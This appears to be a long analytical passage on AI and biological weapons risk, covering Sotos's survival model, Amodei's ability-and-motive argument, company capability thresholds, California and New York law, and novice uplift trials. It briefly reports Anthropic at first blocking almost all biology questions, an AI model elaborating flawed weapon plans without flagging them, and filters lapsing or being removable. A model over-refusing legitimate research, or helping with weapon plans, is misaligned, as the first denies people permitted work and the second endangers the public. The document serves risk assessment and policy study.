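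The second case is closer to our situation, because we don't know the general level of P. That level depends on things that affect everyone, such as how often people want mass death and whether a suitable organism is possible. Putting an average guess for P straight into the formula will therefore understate the chance of survival. The higher estimate that corrects for this is not reassuring, because it combines a one-in-two chance that there is no danger with a one-in-two chance of almost certain disaster.

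### What nine years of survival show

Sotos first circulated the model in 2017. With 180,000 holders and a P of one in a million, civilisation had about a 20 per cent chance of surviving the nine years since. Its survival is evidence against those figures, but not enough to refute them. Someone who initially thought that a P of one in a million and a P of one in a billion were equally likely should now favour one in a billion by about five to one.

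Nobody could observe that the human race had died out, so survivors will always find that they have survived, however lucky they were. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can conclude from this. The problem is smaller for the collapse of technology that Sotos models than for extinction, because many people could live through a collapse and would know that it had happened.

Failed attempts are better evidence, because people survive to report them. If one attempt in ten succeeded, holders would have to make almost two attempts a year to end civilisation at the rate Sotos's figures imply, and about 15 should have failed in the last nine years. There is no public record of anywhere near that many, although the authorities can overlook a failed attack, as the Japanese police did with Aum's first releases.

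Civilisation's survival is also evidence only about E and P together. If Esvelt is right that nobody had a credible pandemic weapon in 2021 or 2022, civilisation would have survived those years however many people wanted to destroy it. A low E would then explain its survival, and we could not infer from it what people would do once thousands of them had such a weapon.

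## Thresholds in AI companies' safety policies and in law

Sotos feared that software could enable thousands more people to cause a catastrophe. AI companies now have to judge whether each new model does this. Several leading companies use capability thresholds. These companies describe in advance what level of help with weapons would be too much, test whether new models reach that level, and take stronger precautions when one does.

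AI companies do not take the strongest precautions with every model, because precautions cost money and can block legitimate work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that filters to detect and block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology questions to its model Claude Fable 5. Research on a medicine can look like research on a poison. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

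### Ability and motive

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei returns to Joy's warning of 2000. Mass killing requires both ability and motive, and he thinks the same person has tended not to have both. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that a model could guide a user through weeks or months of work, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. The loner would then have the biologist's ability but would still lack the biologist's reasons to hold back.

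In terms of Sotos's model, the people AI adds to E would have a higher P than those already in it. Suppose 30,000 specialists each have a one-in-100-million chance of attacking in a given year, and AI adds a million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance. The number of capable people rises about 34-fold, but the expected number of attacks rises more than 3,000-fold, from one every 3,300 years to one a year.

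There is little evidence that people with the ability to carry out deadly attacks lack the motive. Amodei lists exceptions, including Bruce Ivins, Aum Shinrikyo and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs for nearly twenty years before the FBI caught him. Many terrorists are also fairly well educated. Amodei replies that if an attack takes great ability, only able people will succeed, even if they are less likely than others to want to kill. He predicts that less able people would begin to attack if AI removed the need for ability, and compares this with school shootings, which take little skill.

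This seems to conflict with Righetti's estimate that laboratory biologists are ten to thirty times as likely as other people to attempt a biological attack in a given year. Both could be right if people rarely attempt what they know they cannot do. In that case, the current rate of attempts among untrained people is a poor guide to how often they would try with a capable model.

In 2023, sceptics of the biological danger from AI said that everything a model could tell an attacker was already on Google. Amodei replies that genomes are freely available but some key steps and much practical know-how are not, and that by the end of that year models were giving information on some steps that a search could not find. Sceptics then objected that models offered theory and could not help anyone through the whole process. In response, Amodei cites Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested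 that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The strength of this reply depends on how likely a novice was to succeed without AI, because a very small chance is still small after it doubles.

A third objection is that society has other ways to stop an attacker, such as making suppliers of synthetic DNA check their orders. Amodei supports such checks but notes that the United States did not require them when he wrote. In one study, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that contained the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus.

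Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who could misuse a model may not try. A biological weapon could infect its maker, is hard to aim at particular victims and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. Few disturbed people would have the patience for months of work. He adds that murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the change.

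Amodei still considers this "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, ideological terrorists such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 are often patient, and someone needs to act only once on the wish to kill as many people as possible. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years. He doesn't estimate how many would try. His point about fashions could also support the opposite conclusion, because a method that nobody uses could become popular after one success.

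### What the companies' thresholds specify

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain known weapons of these kinds and use them. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the "scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new ones.

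OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels. A model at the High level gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model at the Critical level could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of creating a threat without human help. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

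| Threshold | Who gets help | What help | How much harm | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" with a known weapon | "Catastrophic damages", with no figure | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Do the work of a world-leading specialist | At least comparable to COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
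| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help with a known threat | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody | Develop a new threat, or complete the work alone | As for High | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | "Uplift" in a set of reference scenarios | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not stated |

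The OpenAI harm figures come from its general definition of severe harm, which applies to the whole framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe nearly the same novice, but neither specifies how often that novice must succeed. One critic objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that a model could meet the High threshold whether it enabled 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If a thousand novices tried, the first reading would give a one-in-ten chance of a single success, and the second would give a thousand successes. Of the parts of a complete threshold listed in the first section, the companies specify the group fairly well and the harm loosely, but they omit the probability and say little about the defences an attacker would face.

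Comparing every model with the same baseline year captures increases in risk that build up over several models. If a company compared each model only with the one before, five successive models could each raise a novice's chance of success by 30 per cent, and none might count as a significant change. Together they would raise it 3.7-fold. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 and Anthropic's of 2023 both predate most of the improvement.

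The thresholds have changed several times. In 2025 OpenAI reduced its four levels to two. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's earlier thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the current ones cover only the first two. The change makes some sense given the history of the home-made atomic bomb, since a model's advice would not provide the plutonium needed to build one.

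Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams that included experts, and Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could help. His objection is reasonable, because a model that let an existing team of experts work ten times faster, without replacing any of them, could have met the old threshold but might not meet the new one. But the new wording is easier to test because it specifies the team, the year of comparison and the harm.

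Anthropic has also changed its commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic still commits to a minimum set of protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

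### Limits on ability and limits on risk

None of the novice thresholds depends on how many people would misuse a model, the uncertainty behind Amodei's best objection. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold might be that a model must not add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people.

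Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Capability thresholds and risk thresholds can diverge widely. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a working weapon from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. If 50 novices try each year, the model adds one expected success a year. If one novice tries every ten years, the model adds one expected success every 500 years. The model's capability is the same in both cases, but the added risk differs by a factor of 500.

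Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because they concern the harm itself and because a company that sets a limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it has taken is acceptable. But estimates of risk from AI are still very unreliable, and a firm limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first choose a risk threshold, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then base their decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities.

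This would take a model like Righetti's. A company that would accept at most a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic would have to act on the model's estimate of about 1 per cent for the most helpful AI. But a different guess about how many people would try to cause one could put the same AI well within the limit.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions, numerical or qualitative.

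Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The standard was demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies have written rather than what they do. Even so, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold that has no measurable conditions.

### The ASL-3 decision

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards without establishing that a model had crossed the threshold for them. Its policy at the time matched dangerous capabilities to sets of safeguards, and ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-3 safeguards include filters, controls on who may bypass them, and better security against theft of the model.

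In May 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with expert probing, virology questions and a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic concluded in its *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out help at the ASL-3 level, and it released the model with ASL-3 protections. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

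Ruling out a capability is easier than proving it. A model that fails simple questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through the whole process of making a weapon, but one that answers them well might still fail to help someone whose cultures keep dying. Proof would require novices to try to make a weapon, which nobody could responsibly arrange, so companies rely on proxies.

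If a company takes precautions as soon as it can no longer rule out a danger, when it acts depends partly on how accurate its tests are. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it multiplies a novice's chance of success by five, and one model's measured effect is 2.5, accurate to within a factor of two. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.25 to 5, so the company could not rule out the danger. If the tests were accurate to within a factor of 1.5, the range for the same model would be about 1.7 to 3.75, and the company could rule out the danger.

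Acting on doubt is sensible when a mistake could kill many people and the precautions are affordable. But this means Anthropic became too unsure to continue as before in May 2025, which may be earlier than when any model could help a novice build a weapon. A record of such decisions cannot show how quickly the danger is growing unless the tests stay the same. A company may also find it harder to admit doubt when the precautions would be very expensive.

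By September 2026 Anthropic was more definite about known weapons. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities and could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Its uncertainty was now about new weapons, which CB-2 covers. It had judged that the earlier Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for previous models and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, again with some uncertainty.

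In 2025 Anthropic treated a model that might have crossed a threshold as if it had, but in 2026 it concluded that models which might be close to CB-2 had probably not crossed it. It still added protections against help with new weapons. A forum post, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, argues that companies should set warning levels below the main thresholds, each tied to a particular obstacle that a model has helped to remove. These levels would suit a process with several hard steps, such as the one Sandberg and Nelson modelled, because companies would see which obstacles had been removed before the last one was gone.

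*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, agreed that the model was unlikely to meet CB-2 but criticised the evidence. The conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, of whom three assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic had also not reported any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, though it had sought one for other risks.

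OpenAI has had the same difficulty with hacking. It had judged earlier models to be at the High level for cyberattacks, but in 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that a later model had reached the Critical level.

### Safeguards after the threshold

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the danger depends on how well the protections work. Even a well-defined and correctly applied threshold can fail to protect anyone if the company does not notice that a filter is off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Its filters for biological weapons had not run on contractor traffic for eleven months, a total of 133 million exchanges.

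Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two releases of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, while organisations that do beneficial research in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. A capability threshold that considers only the underlying model would treat the two releases alike, even though they differ in who could misuse the model's full abilities.

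On 30 November 2026, three weeks after the 5.2 release, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Ending the pause depends on the filters, not on whether the next model meets CB-2. This makes the decision closer to a limit on risk, though Anthropic has not attached a probability to it. The pause covers only one company, and such filters do little for open-weight models because users can remove them.

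### What the law counts as catastrophic

Companies can revise their own thresholds whenever they like, but changing a threshold set in law requires a legislature to act. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon or evading its developer's control.

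New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she negotiated amendments that changed these figures to match California's. In early December 2026, Congress had several proposals on frontier AI before it but had passed none.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents, including the risk that AI makes it significantly easier for malicious people to attempt an attack. The code does not set a threshold for the number of deaths, and companies must define their own levels of acceptable risk. This leaves room to adapt, but two companies could comply with very different limits.

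California requires large developers to publish and follow a policy for managing catastrophic risks, but none of these laws forbids a model that could contribute to more than 50 deaths. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vague threshold is therefore a problem for courts as well as for outside researchers.

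Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something much worse than California does. In its scaling policy, the term refers generally to the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company addresses California's definition in a separate document. Anyone who reads that a model poses little catastrophic risk therefore needs to know which definition applies.

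The table compares several levels of harm with California's figure.

| Level of harm | Deaths | Multiple of California's figure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50, including serious injuries | 1 |
| OpenAI's severe harm, taking "thousands" as 2,000 | 2,000, including grave injuries | 40 |
| Lower limit for a global catastrophe | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Anthropic's CB-2, using an estimate of COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021 | About 15 million | 300,000 |
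| Bostrom's devastation of civilisation | 1.23 billion | About 25 million |
| Human extinction | 8.2 billion | 164 million |

Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on whether humanity's loss is permanent, not only on the number of casualties. California's casualty figure is closer to the toll of past terrorist attacks. Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway would have met that figure if at least 38 of the thousands of people injured were seriously hurt.

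### Fifty deaths as an early marker

A low threshold is practical because a court or regulator could establish that an incident had met it, and most people would still be alive to respond. A threshold set at extinction could never provide such a warning. Small and large biological attacks also share their early steps. If a model helped a novice make a biological weapon that killed 60 people, the attack would show that the novice could get past obstacles that stopped Aum, even if the weapon did not spread. Governments could then tighten controls before someone tried a worse weapon.

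Smaller incidents might also help researchers estimate the risk of larger ones. In many kinds of disaster, the number of events that kill more than *x* people is roughly proportional to *x* to the power −*a*. If *a* is 1, attacks that kill more than 10 million people will be 200,000 times rarer than attacks that kill more than 50, the legal figure. If *a* is 0.5, they will be only about 450 times rarer. With one attack above the legal figure each year, a global catastrophe would happen on average every 200,000 years in the first case and about every 450 years in the second. Researchers would need many incidents to estimate *a*, and the pattern might not hold for organisms that spread by themselves.

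Many incidents above the legal threshold would not be evidence that a small group could destroy civilisation. A cyberattack could do a billion dollars' worth of damage without killing anyone. A chemical weapon could kill 60 people but could not spread and kill millions. If regulators counted all such events together, they could mistake a run of cyberattacks for a step towards catastrophe, and a decline in cyberattacks could hide progress towards a dangerous pathogen. A useful record would separate weapons that can spread by themselves from those that cannot.

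The lack of incidents could also be misleading. If Kaufman is right that people who want to kill everyone would not bother with small attacks, their first attack might be the catastrophe. Company thresholds have an advantage here because developers can test a model's abilities before anyone dies, provided the tests measure abilities that would help a real attacker.

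## Laboratory trials of novices helped by AI

A model that can answer hard questions about biology may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, an American research nonprofit, tested how much AI helps such people by running a randomised controlled trial, which assigns participants by chance to work with or without the help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT.) The trial was the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had involved ten people or fewer, or had covered only short tasks.

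### The Active Site trial

Active Site recruited 153 people from around Boston. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half came from biological subjects. About four in five were undergraduates. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI models. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

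The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them. Kathleen Vogel, a leading advocate of the tacit-knowledge view, sat on the trial's advisory board.

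Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its published genetic sequence. Before the work began, Active Site registered its main measure of success, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

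| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the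 odds.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, since a trial of its size would almost certainly have detected a fivefold improvement. For these tasks, the interval includes the doubling of success that Amodei cites from the same period but excludes the tripling.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered.

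The results for partial progress are more favourable to AI. Active Site divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Depending on the task, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 per cent. People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. A group that fails at the last step has no virus, so partial progress matters to the threshold only if extra time would turn it into success. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might, for example, finish in twelve.

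Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model. Participants who used AI heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells than those who used it less.

### Wrong advice as a second cause

Some commentators took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge is a barrier, because a model can describe a technique but can't pass on the practical skill. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The success rates for the separate tasks fitted the first explanation badly. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded, and AI seemed to help. AI did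 not improve the success rate for assembling DNA, although that task begins with a problem that can be solved using only a computer.

To investigate that puzzle, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND compared the participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Each participant had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, and then a suitable method of joining them. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 made the correct products, so nearly four in five seemed to have failed at the lab work.

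But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the rate based on the original count.

Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for this task. The reanalysis shows how much these errors may have mattered. Poor advice was a second cause of the null result, which people had read as proof of a tacit-knowledge barrier. This cause may disappear much faster than the barrier, because a company can correct bad advice in its next model, while each novice still has to practise.

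If good advice had led all 60 people to use the right pieces and method, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32 per cent of the AI group, compared with 18 per cent of the group without AI. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the rest. Lack of skill would have remained a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 failed despite having a workable plan.

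Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and cope much better with badly worded questions. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but better answers don't guarantee one, because a novice can misread a correct answer, or follow it and still contaminate the cells. MATS's *Active Site*, an advertisement for a research placement, mentions a new study of novices in 2026 that should test more directly whether the effect has grown.

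### How much protection inexperience gives

In October 2026, Mak and two SecureBio colleagues had published a broader argument that inexperience is a weak defence. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. It objects that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to a leading expert's judgement, which makes a series of very different obstacles look like one high barrier.

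Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure correctly takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common failures. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills.

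They think those skills are easy to acquire because instructions are widely available, people can become competent within weeks, and many procedures work despite mistakes. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

Active Site's results support part of this argument. With only the internet for guidance, most novices learned to grow human cells within eight weeks. But only about one in fifteen completed all three core tasks, even though Active Site simplified some of the work and supplied the equipment. Students on a degree course also have teachers, unlike a group in hiding. The claim about the simplest path is hard to check in public because a convincing demonstration would amount to instructions.

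Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. This case is better evidence about chemistry than about pathogens, which Danzig thought took more hands-on skill.

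Sceptics such as Katelyn Jetelina, in *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), point out that AI mainly supplies knowledge, while making a dangerous pathogen also takes equipment, laboratory skill and time for repeated attempts. Viruses are also seldom both highly lethal and highly contagious, and changing this is very hard. Jetelina leaves open how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is everything else.

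Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that even professional scientists, who use AI a great deal, get less help from it in the laboratory than in their desk work.

Part of the reason may be that models are poor at deciding what to try next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them to choose the next step in 20 cases. The agents interpreted past experiments well, but the best two met only about 41 per cent of the criteria for a good decision. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. Novices, unlike experts, usually could not supply such hints. The test is small, and its criteria come from what each laboratory decided, which may not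 have been the only sensible choice.

The evidence so far supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills and the sceptics on the complete process. It does not show how long that process would take a determined novice, because Active Site's participants had to stop after eight weeks.

### Other trials

AI has a much larger effect on work that needs only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on several sets of biology problems. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is an odds ratio.

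*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares this result with Active Site's and suggests that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people who have studied some biology at university may benefit more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials of beginners will underestimate how much AI helps biology graduates.

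The UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, is more alarmed than Active Site's result would justify. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus. This need not conflict with Active Site's result, since writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out. The institute also found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This comes closer to contradicting Active Site's result, but it is evidence of uplift only if similar people fail without AI.

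In a September 2025 post that the website AI for Less Suffering quotes, Anthropic reported no evidence of uplift in its own laboratory study, but noted that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. AI can't improve results much on a test that nearly everyone passes without it. Active Site had the opposite problem, because so few people completed its core tasks that chance could easily hide a moderate effect.

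Trials by AI companies have mostly measured planning. Anthropic has run several in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some people used Claude and others had only basic internet resources. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one with groups of eight to ten people, in which the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In July 2025 the institute listed no human uplift trials by the six other AI companies it reviewed.

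For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody in either group produced a complete, working procedure.

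In five further runs, the model worked alone with extra software tools and averaged 4.0 critical failures. The biologists seem to have added little to the model's performance. If that holds for other tasks, a user's training may soon matter less for planning than for laboratory work.

In a second trial, ten biologists used the same model to develop plans for a catastrophic biological agent. Graders judged no plan to be both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. The model sometimes elaborated on an unworkable idea without pointing out the flaws, which is a particular danger for users who can't spot them themselves.

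By November 2026 participants found the models far more useful, but the plans they wrote were still weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from two exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2. Of 32 participants, 27 thought that without the model the task would have been impossible in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz expects a sudden improvement at some point and doubts that this kind of test would reveal it in advance.

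These studies found large effects in exercises done on paper and small effects in laboratory work. Part of the difference may be due to the age of the models, because the laboratory trials used models from 2025, while the newest models have been tested only on paper exercises.

### Why a perfect trial would not locate the threshold

Trials of difficult tasks need many participants because successes are rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices succeed without AI and 10 per cent succeed with it. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

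n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With these success rates, n is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. The trial would need about 860 people, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited. If the task were harder and AI doubled the success rate from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, the trial would need about 4,600 people. A more realistic trial will usually have a lower success rate and so need more people.

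METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published reflections by one of the Active Site trial's authors. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. At the same cost per person, a trial with 860 people would cost nearly $11 million, although the real figure would be lower because most costs are fixed. The author considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

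Results also go out of date quickly. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. The author proposes running trials about twice a year, as a check on the quicker tests that companies can apply to every model. A company could then tighten its safeguards if a trial produced worrying results after a model's release. This would not work for an open-weight model, which its maker cannot withdraw.

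Trials also have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous pathogens. Active Site's virus cannot reproduce by itself and is simpler to make than influenza. The participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, as people making a real attempt could. METR acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI does in the real world.

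The volunteers also differ from attackers. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and none of them had to hide. An attacker might persist for years, as Aum did, or might be less patient than the volunteers, who attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions.

A trial also measures the average participant, but the threshold may depend on a few unusually capable people. If AI enabled one novice in 100 to succeed and made no difference to the rest, it would have added less than one success, on average, to Active Site's AI group. Across a million people with the same motive, it would add 10,000 successes.

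Novices may not be the most important group to test. The suspicious biological work that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 came from trained researchers. However, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought AI's main threat was that it lowers the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Trials with expert teams would be harder to run, according to METR, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

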